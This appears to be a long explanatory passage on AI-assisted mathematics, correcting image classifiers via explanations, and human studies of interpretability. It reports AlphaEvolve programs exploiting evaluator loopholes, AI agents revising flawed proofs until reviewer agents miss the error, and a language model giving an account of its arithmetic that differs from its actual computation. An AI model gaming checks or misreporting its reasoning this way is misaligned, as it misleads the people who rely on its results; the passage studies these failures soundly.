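Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve much more broadly, on 67 problems, in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. His team needed a day or two per result, often in fields where they weren't experts.

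How much Georgiev and colleagues could learn from reading AlphaEvolve's programs depended on how they used the system. In search mode, each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. Programs that search broadly tend to do well at first, and programs that make fine adjustments tend to do well later. The final object may therefore come from a series of programs, and reading only the last one explains little about how the object was found. The researchers accept this limitation because they can still study the object itself.

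In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve looks for one program that works for every size of a problem. Such a program is harder to find but more likely to express a general idea. Georgiev and colleagues got more general programs when they showed AlphaEvolve solutions only for small cases.

They used this mode for Kakeya sets. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction within a finite grid of points, and the goal is to make it as small as possible. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a new construction. Another Google system, Deep Think, derived and proved a formula for its size, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer can check. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

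Mathematicians contributed more to the result on the related Nikodym sets. AlphaEvolve's first construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse, even with Deep Think. The mathematicians replaced them with simpler surfaces, added a probabilistic argument and obtained a better result than AlphaEvolve's. As with the symmetric admissible sets, the program's output was a starting point.

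### The value of advice

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem, and that an insightful piece of advice almost always led to significantly better results. They base this on impressions from their own work and don't give a measured comparison of experts with other users.

One informative experiment involved Nikodym sets in a two-dimensional grid of q² points, where q is the square of a prime. Mathematicians already knew how to build such a set that leaves out about q^(3/2) points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only on the order of q log q points, which is far fewer when q is large. The researchers then told it that a set of the known size was possible, but not how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually matched the known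 result.

Knowing what is achievable can therefore help a search even without knowing how to achieve it. The students in Acuña and Parada's championship had a similar advantage, because they always saw how far they were from the best tour. But on an open problem nobody knows for certain what is achievable, so this hint would be a guess.

### Programs that exploit the evaluator

An evolved program only has to satisfy the evaluator, which may not check exactly what its author intended. Georgiev and colleagues observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes instead of genuine solutions. Some loopholes arose because an evaluator checked a condition only at separate points, although the condition had to hold everywhere. For example, an evaluator that tests whether a function is positive at every whole number would accept cos(2πx), which equals 1 at every whole number but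 −1 halfway between them. Other loopholes arose when the evaluation relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

The Foldit players who designed greasy molecules had found a similar gap, and the chemists closed it by changing the score. Reading a program can help reveal that it exploits such a gap, but this is harder when the program has hundreds of lines. An exact evaluator, as in the cap set problem, or a separate proof is safer. An exact evaluator also makes it less important that the language model is a black box. Mathematicians can confirm that a cap set is valid without knowing how the model came to write the program, which they could learn only by tracing the computation inside the model.

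### A workbench for mathematicians

Many mathematical questions require a proof, which is harder to score than a cap set. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system for working on such questions. The user discusses the question with a coordinating program and approves a list of goals. Several AI agents (programs that run language models and can use tools) then search the literature, run calculations and attempt proofs in parallel. Other agents review the results.

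The user can read margin notes on where a claim comes from and the working papers, including failed attempts. They can also suggest a method or start a new line of work while the agents are running. This makes the system at least partly a glass-box algorithm, although the models behind the agents remain black boxes.

The mathematician Marc Lackenby used it to solve a problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open questions about groups. One can define a group by listing generators and the relations they satisfy. For instance, a single generator a with the relation a³ = 1 defines a group of three elements, and without that relation the group would be infinite. The problem asks whether every finite group has a finite list of generators and relations in which removing any one relation makes the group infinite. If we added the redundant relation a⁶ = 1 to the example, the list would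 no longer qualify, because removing a⁶ = 1 would leave the group finite, but the group would still have the original list.

Lackenby typed in the problem, and the system tried to both prove and disprove the statement. It returned a proof that its own reviewer had marked as flawed. Lackenby read the proof and the criticism, saw a "really, really clever proof strategy" and realised he knew how to fill the gap. The system wrote up the corrected proof, which shows that the answer is yes. He then generalised the result and added examples, and a final AI review found two minor errors.

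Lackenby thinks the system works best for people who know the field. His own case supports this, since a user who couldn't repair the proof would have been left with a failed attempt. Gergely Bérczi gave the system background notes and received proofs of two conjectures, but people were still checking the proofs in detail when Zheng and colleagues wrote. A third mathematician, Semon Rezchikov, got a useful lemma and abandoned an unpromising idea sooner than he otherwise would have. Zheng and colleagues selected these cases and acknowledge that other users found the system less effective.

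They also tested the system without human help on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. It solved 23 of 48 problems (48 per cent), the highest score at the time, while the underlying model alone had solved 19 per cent. The system probably used more computation than earlier entrants, because it could call the language model and generate text without limit. The result shows that much of the system's ability doesn't depend on the user, but the test didn't measure how much a user adds.

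The AI reviewers can be misled in much the same way as AlphaEvolve's evaluators. When an agent can't repair a flawed argument, it may keep revising until the reviewers no longer detect the error. Zheng and colleagues say this is relatively rare, but the resulting arguments can be hard for people to untangle too. In other cases the agents and reviewers never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with each round. Mathematicians also tend to associate neat typesetting with careful work, but language models typeset incorrect proofs just as neatly as correct ones. An expert may need days to check a 20-page proof that the system can write in minutes.

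## Correcting an image classifier through its explanations

An image classifier outputs only a label, so a person needs some kind of explanation to know which part of the image produced it. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) used such explanations to find and correct a fault in a network that detects a plant disease. They call the approach explanatory interactive learning. The program shows a person its prediction and an explanation, the person corrects either one, and the program learns from the correction.

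### Infected leaves on agar

The disease, Cercospora leaf spot, damages sugar beet worldwide. The researchers sprayed plants with spores, cut discs two centimetres wide from the leaves, laid them on agar (a nutrient jelly) and photographed each disc on five consecutive days. Their camera recorded light well beyond the visible range. Of the 2,410 images, 1,906 showed leaves from infected plants, but only about half of these leaves had visible spots.

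A neural network trained on the full spectrum reached a balanced accuracy of 99 per cent on new images. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on healthy and infected leaves, so a network that classified every leaf as infected would score 50 per cent. The researchers found 99 per cent suspiciously high for such a difficult task. Saliency maps showed that the network relied on the leaf when it classified a leaf as healthy, but on the agar when it classified a leaf as infected, even if the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently. The network could use this difference in the laboratory, but not in a field, where plants don't grow on agar.

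### From gradients to a heat map

The simplest heat map colours the pixels with the largest gradients. The gradient of the output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes as that pixel gets brighter. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the pixels.

Schramowski and colleagues used a coarser method called Grad-CAM. It works on the network's last convolutional layer, a set of small maps that each record where in the image a certain pattern occurs.

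1. The program runs the image through the network and picks a class, such as "infected".
2. It computes the gradient of that class's score with respect to every position in every map.
3. It averages the gradients within each map to get one weight per map.
4. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets negative values to zero.
5. It enlarges the result to the size of the image.

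Suppose one map responds to leaf spots and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds to discoloured agar and has a weight of 2. A position with a spot value of 3 and no agar gets 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A position with an agar value of 4 and no spots gets 2 × 4 = 8, so the heat map is brightest over the agar.

### A penalty on the wrong reasons

To correct the network, the researchers changed what training minimises. They adapted a formula that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had introduced. For a single image it is

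loss = −log(probability of the correct class) + λ₁ · Σ (A_d · g_d)² + λ₂ · Σ θ²

The first term is the usual prediction error. In the second, A_d is 1 if a person has marked pixel d as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and g_d is the gradient of the summed log probabilities of all the classes with respect to that pixel. The last term is a standard penalty on large parameters θ. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts.

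A small example uses images with four pixels, two of leaf and two of agar, where 1 means discoloured and 0 means normal. In an image of an infected leaf, the leaf pixels are 1 and 0, and so are the agar pixels. A simple model multiplies each pixel by a weight w_d, adds the products to get s, and gives the probability of infection as p = 1 / (1 + e^−s). For this model, g_d equals w_d · (1 − 2p). A biologist marks both agar pixels, λ₁ is 0.01, and we can leave out the last term.

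| Model relies on | Weights | Probability of infection | Prediction error | Penalty | Total loss | Probability if the agar looks normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agar | 0, 0, 3, 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Both | 1, 0, 2, 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Leaf | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

For the model that relies on agar, g is 3 × (1 − 2 × 0.953), or about −2.72. Its square is about 7.4, which gives a penalty of 0.07. The prediction error is the same for all three models, so ordinary training on this image would not separate them, but the penalty is lowest for the model that uses only the leaf.

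Developers usually choose a setting such as λ₁ by testing accuracy on held-out data, but here those data contain the same misleading clue. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction error. If the penalty is much larger, the network stops learning to predict.

Schramowski and colleagues penalised gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels, to match their Grad-CAM maps. They then retrained the network from its original starting values. The human contribution was small. A plant physiologist looked at the predictions and heat maps and decided the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction, and the researchers applied her rule to every image. Because the rule was the same for every image, they could also have blanked out the background before training. The penalty is more useful when people mark only some images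 or aren't sure of their marks, because it discourages the network from using a region without removing that region. In one of Ross and colleagues' experiments on toy images, marking 50 examples, 0.2 per cent of the data, was enough to switch a network from one rule to another.

### Counterexamples instead of a penalty

The penalty requires gradients, which excludes models such as decision trees. Teso and Kersting proposed CAIPI, a method that adds explanations to active learning and works with any classifier.

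CAIPI explains each prediction with LIME, a program that hides different parts of the input, records how the output changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation includes something irrelevant, the user marks the irrelevant part. CAIPI then makes several copies of the example with that part altered, gives them the same label and adds them to the training data.

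In the four-pixel case, CAIPI could copy the image, change the discoloured agar pixel to 0 and label the copy "infected". The model that relies on agar gives this copy only a 0.50 probability of being infected, so its prediction error rises from 0.05 to 0.69, while the error of the model that relies on the leaf stays at 0.05. The alteration has to break the misleading pattern, so copying the marked part from other examples of the same class, which Teso and Kersting also suggest, would not help if the agar under every infected leaf looked the same.

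They tested the method on 70,000 small pictures of clothing with a grey patch in one corner. In the training pictures the shade of the patch revealed the type of clothing, and in the test pictures it was random. The network's test accuracy was 48 per cent without corrections, 82 per cent with one counterexample per training picture and 85 per cent with three. Training with Ross and colleagues' penalty also gave 85 per cent. A program simulated the user and marked every patch perfectly, which real users might not do.

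### Accuracy before and after correction

Schramowski and colleagues had no test images of leaves without the misleading agar, so they made some by replacing everything outside the leaf with a uniform average. They also corrected a network that recognised horses partly by a text tag in the corner of the photographs.

| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves, full spectrum, original background | 99% | 95% |
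| Leaves, background replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Leaves, background replaced by the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |
| Leaves, visible colours only, original background | 89% | 87% |
| Photographs of horses, cats, birds, buses and dogs | 78% | 73% |

Accuracy on the original leaf images fell because agar is a reliable clue in them, and a network that stops using it has to classify some leaves on weaker evidence. Accuracy would also fall if doctors corrected the asthma term in the pneumonia model and tested it on the old records. But a fall doesn't prove that a correction has worked, since bad training also lowers accuracy. The tests with changed backgrounds give better evidence. With one of these backgrounds, the uncorrected network did no better than guessing, while the corrected one still got 82 per cent right.

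The corrected network's accuracy also fell when the background changed, from 95 per cent to 87 or 82. The network may still use the agar a little. Each position in the last layer draws on a wide area of the image, so a position over the leaf can carry information about the agar next to it, which the penalty wouldn't catch. The artificial backgrounds might also have lowered accuracy because the training images contained nothing like them.

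The network given only visible colours never fully stopped using the background, although the researchers tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000. They think this is because the clearest signs of infection on the leaf lie outside the visible range, so this network had little besides the background to use.

### Trust in a model that explains itself

Schramowski and colleagues also studied whether explanations affect trust. They showed 106 people a simulated AI learning to classify black-and-white images of nine pixels. The participants knew the rule that an image is positive if both top corners are white. Over 30 images, the AI's accuracy rose in stages from 50 to 100 per cent. One group saw only the AI's predictions and the right answers. A second group also saw explanations that came to highlight the two top corners, and a third saw explanations that settled on the wrong pixels.

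Overall trust was significantly lower in the third group than in the other two, even though the predictions were identical. In the first two groups, people became more confident over time that the AI had learned the correct rule, but in the third their confidence didn't change significantly. Correct explanations did not significantly raise overall trust compared with no explanations. An earlier study by Teso and Kersting with 17 students had found a larger benefit from correct explanations. In that study, 35 per cent believed the AI had learned the correct rule after seeing no explanations, 65 per cent after correct explanations and 12 per cent after wrong ones.

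These results suggest that people notice a wrong explanation when they know the right one. Participants couldn't correct the AI in either study, so the studies don't show whether correcting a model makes people trust it more.

### Heat maps that hardly depend on the network

A correction based on a heat map can only work if the map is faithful. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps are faithful by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what the network has learned, so faithful maps should change. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

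Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any training. Two other methods gave maps in which a bird was still recognisable after several layers were randomised, although the positive and negative values no longer matched the original. Heat maps could easily mislead people who judge them by whether they highlight the right object.

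Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images may have caused these failures. If a picture contains one centred object, even a random network might respond mostly to that object, so similar maps for trained and random networks are little evidence about the method. They built images from two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one.

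This is a fair defence of Guided Backpropagation, but it also makes passing the test a weaker reason to choose other methods. Schramowski and colleagues chose Grad-CAM because it had passed, but passing shows only that a map depends on the network's weights. Such a map can still highlight the wrong region. For the leaves, the accuracy figures are better evidence. Changing the background caused a sharp drop in the uncorrected network's accuracy, which confirms that it relied on the agar.

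### Spurious features that nobody suspects

The agar was visible in every image, and the physiologist knew that it was irrelevant. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a network as relying on such a feature if adding it to images of other classes changed the prediction to the class it had been added to in training more than 85 per cent of the time.

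Heat maps highlighted the tag and the stripes in images that contained them. But a user who doesn't suspect the tag might only look at images without it, where a heat map can't highlight it. The blur was hard to detect even for someone looking for it. The maps also often highlighted the tag for networks that didn't use it.

The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants were warned about possible spurious features. The table shows the median answers for classifiers that relied on such a feature.

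| Explanation | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people somewhat more doubtful, but only those who had both a warning and named concepts tended to reject the faulty classifier. The concept method, TCAV, measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with example images, so someone has to think of the concept first.

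*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task, and argues more optimistically that some may reveal unknown spurious features. Ross and colleagues had earlier suggested a search that doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular feature. It trains a network, marks the pixels with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trains another network with those marks, and repeats. This produces a series of networks that rely on different features, like a small sample from a Rashomon set. On handwritten digits with misleading grey patches, the second network no longer relied on the patches. An expert still has to decide which network uses the right features, but choosing among several explanations may be easier than finding a fault in one.

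### Correcting named concepts

As Rudin pointed out, a heat map doesn't show how the network uses the part it highlights. If every cube in the training images is grey, a network may learn to recognise greyness instead of cubes. The map would highlight the cube whether the network used its colour or its shape, and marking the cube as irrelevant would rule out its shape as well as its colour. The user needs a way to say that colour doesn't matter. *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) extends explanatory interactive learning so that explanations and corrections refer to concepts instead of pixels.

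Concept bottleneck models, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues presented in 2020, have two parts. The first estimates a set of named concepts from the image, and the second predicts the label from those estimates alone. Training therefore requires images annotated with both the concepts and the final label.

Suppose such a model for leaves uses two concepts, spots and yellowing, and computes s = −2 + 3 × spots + 1 × yellowing. For one image it estimates 0.1 for spots and 0.8 for yellowing, so s is −0.9 and the probability of infection is 0.29. A biologist who can see spots on the leaf changes the estimate for spots to 1, which raises s to 1.8 and the probability to 0.86. She has corrected this prediction without retraining the model, but the model could make the same mistake on the next leaf.

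The second part of the model can be a glass box, as it is here, but the part that estimates the concepts is usually an ordinary neural network. That network could learn to estimate "spots" from the agar, and the user would see only a plausible number. The model also can't use anything its designers didn't name. Schramowski and colleagues' corrected network could still classify infected leaves that had no visible symptoms, which a model restricted to spots and yellowing could not do reliably.

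### Corrections in 2025 and 2026

Another weakness of a penalty on gradients is that a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. The output can be flat around a training image, making the penalty almost zero, and still change abruptly when the agar looks quite different. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, argue that unreliable heat maps are a poor guide for training, and also require the explanation to be robust. They report 20 per cent fewer errors on test data than the best earlier methods.

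*Feature salience* (2026), which includes experiments with watermarked images, argues that explanations highlight whatever stands out in an image, whether or not it helps with the task. If so, a user could mark a region that the network never used, and the correction would have little effect. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) considers whether guided training changes a model's behaviour or only makes its explanations more plausible. The paper's test images contain misleading patches, backgrounds or colour casts. A colour cast covers the whole image, so a user would have no region to mark.

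Researchers have also applied these ideas to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *GridVQA-X* (2026) describes penalising such a model during training if its attention, or the box it draws around an object, misses the relevant part of the image. The paper uses this technique to train one model that relies on the positions of objects and another that exploits planted shortcuts. Because the researchers know what each model relies on, they can check whether an explanation method distinguishes them.

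*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests vision-language models on spurious features and includes a remedy that needs no retraining. One of its prompts tells the model that the image may contain misleading features, and instructs it to describe them and then answer without using them. This takes much less work than marking regions in thousands of images, but the description may not be faithful, so the model could still rely on a feature it has just described as misleading.

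## Whether people catch a model's errors when they can see how it works

People have to notice a model's errors before they can correct them, and a readable model won't necessarily help them do that. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. The final version, published in 2021, covers four experiments with 3,800 participants.

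### Pricing apartments with a linear model

The participants, American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment: the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, the floor area, the maintenance fee, the days on the market, and the distances to the subway and to a school.

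The researchers varied only how they presented the model. Some participants saw a model that used two of the facts, bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one that used all eight. In each case, half of them could see the model's weights and the other half could not. This gave four groups, and a fifth group had no model. The two-feature model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

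The eight-feature model used the same three numbers and added six weights. The researchers rounded all predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose apartments for which, with one exception, the two models' rounded predictions matched. Any difference in how the groups behaved was therefore due to the presentation, not the predictions.

After ten practice apartments, each participant saw twelve new ones. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The first ten of the twelve were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which made the model's predictions far too high.

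The researchers invented the final apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet (67 square metres). The two-feature model priced it as follows:

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 3 × $350,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Floor area | 726 × $1,000 | $726,000 |
| Adjustment | | −$260,000 |
| Prediction | | $1,516,000 |

With one bathroom, the same apartment would be valued at $816,000. Most apartments with three bathrooms are large, but the formula adds the full $700,000 for two extra bathrooms even if a buyer would rather have that space as living room. The invented apartment has no sale price to compare with the estimate, but the other unusual apartment was real. It had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-feature model predicted a price of $1,190,000, and the apartment sold for $649,000.

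### Understanding the model and correcting it

The table shows the average results of the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, on the ten ordinary apartments.

| | Two weights shown | Eight weights shown | Two weights hidden | Eight weights hidden | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 | |
| Distance between own estimate and model's prediction | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 | |
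| Error in own estimate of the price | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 | $331,000 |

People who saw two weights were by far the best at guessing what the model would predict, which Lipton called simulating the model. People who saw eight weights were the worst, behind even those who saw none. Seeing how a model works therefore doesn't guarantee that people understand it.

Understanding the model also didn't lead people to use it better. The researchers had expected people who could see a model's two weights to follow it more closely than people whose model had eight hidden weights, but they found no significant difference. The published prices imply that the model's average error on these apartments was about $178,000, lower than any group's, so most people would have been more accurate if they had copied its predictions.

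On the three-bathroom apartment, people did better the further their estimates fell below the model's $1.5 million. The four groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million, and people who saw the weights stayed significantly closer to the model. The effect was modest, about $37,000 on average when calculated from the published test statistics, but it went against the researchers' intuition that visible weights would help people catch the mistake. On the real apartment with two bathrooms, seeing the weights did not significantly change how far people moved from the model's prediction. But people who saw them were further from the actual price, and people without a model came closer to it than those who had one.

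To correct the price of the three-bathroom apartment, a participant had to notice the odd layout, realise that the formula adds the full amount for every bathroom, and judge that a buyer wouldn't pay that much. Seeing the weights helps only with the second step. The researchers did all three when they saw the large weight on bathrooms and designed an apartment to exploit it, which they point out would have been harder with a black box. A readable model can therefore help people who are looking for its weaknesses, even if it doesn't help them while they are pricing apartments.

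### The test of information overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran three more experiments to find out why seeing the model's weights had made people worse at catching its errors. In the table, "Following" compares how closely people followed the model's predictions for ordinary apartments when they saw its two weights and when it had eight hidden weights.

| Experiment | Participants | Simulating the model | Following the model | Correcting it on the three-bathroom apartment |
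|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | Best with two visible weights | No significant difference | Worse with visible weights |
| 2. Prices divided by ten | 750 | Best with two visible weights | No significant difference | Worse with visible weights |
| 3. Own estimate first | 1,000 | Not measured | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 4. Warning about odd layouts | 800 | Not measured | Not reported | Worse with visible weights, but only without the warning |

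The second experiment used typical US prices, in case New York's had confused people. In the third, participants estimated all twelve prices before they saw the model, and then revised their estimates. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the distance between the first estimate and the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and ends at $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. This measure didn't differ significantly between people who saw a model's two weights and people whose model had eight hidden ones. It also didn't differ significantly when the researchers attributed a hidden model's predictions to a "human expert" instead of a model.

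In the third experiment, seeing the model's weights no longer made people worse at correcting it. The researchers offered two possible reasons. The weights may have distracted people in the earlier experiments (information overload), whereas people who had already priced an apartment themselves may have looked at its layout more carefully. Alternatively, people may stay close to whatever number they already have in mind. In the earlier experiments, that number was their guess of the model's prediction, and people who understood the formula would have guessed a high price for the three-bathroom apartment.

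The fourth experiment therefore left out the guessing. It used only the two-feature model and showed some participants a message that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. It also included an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. These are the average estimates:

| Apartment | Model's prediction | Weights shown, no warning | Weights hidden, no warning | Weights shown, warning | Weights hidden, warning |
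|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.5 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.1 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Once again, among people who got no warning, those who saw the weights corrected the model less. The warning led everyone to correct it more, and seeing the weights then made no significant difference. That the warning helped is good evidence that people had been overlooking the layout.

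It is weaker evidence that too much information was the cause. The visible two-feature model adds only three numbers to the screen. If overload were the problem, people who saw eight weights should have been much worse at correcting the model than people who saw two, but the researchers found no strong effect of the number of features. They do note that people who saw eight weights were slightly less accurate on ordinary apartments, which fits overload. People who can check the arithmetic may instead mistake a correct calculation for a correct price. The warning would help with that too, because it gives people a reason to doubt the result. The researchers didn't record what participants looked at or thought, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

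### Data scientists and planted problems

Unlike crowd workers, who may never have seen a model, data scientists build them for a living. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists used two popular tools: InterpretML's additive models, which show a curve for each feature, and SHAP, applied to a boosted-tree model. SHAP explains a prediction by dividing its difference from the model's average prediction among the input features. Each feature's share is the change in the output when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features' values could become known.

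Eleven data scientists at a large technology company each explored a model with one of the tools. The model predicted from American census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994. The researchers had planted four problems in the data:

| Planted problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the high earners had their age changed to 38, the average, as if someone had filled in missing values | 4 of 11 |
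| Two features both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours came in arbitrary bands, such as 30 to 60 a week | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names, such as "Federal Employee" and "Federal Worker" | 1 of 11 |

The participants caught a quarter of the problems they could have caught, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted as catching one. They did better on two broader questions. Ten doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve it. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant saw the artificial peak at age 38, didn't know why it was there, and concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense".

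Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Both tools plot a score for how much a feature raises or lowers the prediction. A score of 0.4 for a person's age raises the log odds of a high income by 0.4, which doesn't mean the person has a 40 per cent chance of one. Depending on the type of chart, only 2 to 6 per cent of participants could explain the score accurately, and about half didn't understand it at all. Many mistook it for the model's prediction or the person's actual income group.

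About two thirds of the participants still rated the model as ready to deploy. Some had seen charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important. These participants were less confident in the model but about as willing to deploy it as the others, and few voiced suspicion.

People who used the additive model read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, and found the task less demanding. The research team included developers of InterpretML, so an independent replication would be useful. The study also had no group without tools, so the tools may have helped even though they often weren't enough to reveal a problem.

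### Expertise, stakes and training

Both groups may have lacked the right expertise. An estate agent might have noticed three bathrooms in a small apartment straight away, just as doctors recognised the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model. An exploratory analysis of the survey partly supports this, since people with more machine learning experience, and those who read the charts more accurately, were less willing to deploy the model. But experience did not always help, as one participant with four years of it saw no "red flags" in the rearranged charts.

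The stakes were also low, since the crowd workers received a flat fee however accurate they were and a wrong estimate harmed nobody. People might look more carefully when they are spending their own money or treating a patient, but the apartment experiments didn't test this.

A better display helped, since the warning removed the disadvantage of visible weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them. But warnings would only help catch errors in cases that look unusual, and an asthma patient with pneumonia doesn't. Such a detector would probably have missed the asthma rule's errors.

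Training may also help. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), ten machine learning practitioners tried a new explanation tool. Most used it successfully despite struggling with some of the underlying concepts, and the paper concludes that even experienced users need good tutorials. A tutorial isn't always enough, though, since Kaur's participants also had tutorials, which covered the mathematics and the charts.

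Other experiments have found clear benefits. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two studies in which an AI advised people, one on spotting deceptive texts and the other on judging whether a text was positive or negative. For deceptive texts, all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. The paper also estimates that people who made full use of the explanations and the texts could be roughly 10 to 15 per cent more accurate than with the AI's prediction alone.

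### Clinicians and the wider evidence

Clinicians have expertise and a stake in the outcome, which participants in the apartment experiments lacked. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found 34 studies that measured how AI advice with explanations affected clinical decisions. Of these, 23 reported an improvement and four found no significant change. In one study, accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent with explanations based on example images. In another, the accuracy of neurosurgical diagnoses rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent with AI assistance that included heat maps.

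These results are encouraging, but a count of studies is weak evidence of the size of the effect, and researchers may be more likely to publish improvements. Some of the gain may also come from the AI's advice rather than the explanation. A trial can separate the two only by comparing advice with an explanation to the same advice without one, as the apartment experiments did by showing or hiding the model's weights.

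Trials also need to look separately at cases where the advice is wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of such studies, found that clinicians made substantially worse decisions when the AI's recommendation was incorrect. Individual clinicians often couldn't tell good recommendations from bad ones, although more experienced clinicians trusted the AI less overall. Explanations often raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, as they should, but they sometimes made clinicians more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this danger the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation creates trust the advice doesn't deserve.

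Measuring people's trust and satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* cites a study of treatment recommendations for sepsis in which clinicians found the AI more useful when it came with an explanation. They could have felt this way even if the explanation didn't help them choose the right treatment. The effect on trust also varies. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review in which clear and clinically relevant explanations could raise trust, while confusing ones had no effect or lowered it.

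The broadest recent evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, in medicine and other fields. On average, people did better with AI than alone, but the two together didn't outperform the better of the two working alone. People gained more from AI in studies where it explained its output, but those studies may also have differed from the rest in other ways, such as the difficulty of the task.

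The result is compatible with the apartment experiments. *AutoAnalysis* also found that people gained more when the AI was better than they were at the task. An explanation can then raise average accuracy just by persuading people to accept more of the AI's advice. That persuasion would do harm when the AI is wrong, but an average over all cases can hide the harm.

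## Tracing the computation inside a language model

A language model can explain its own answers, and people may find the explanation persuasive whether or not it matches what the model computed. When researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked their model Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computation behind the answer and found a different method. They used a technique from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025).

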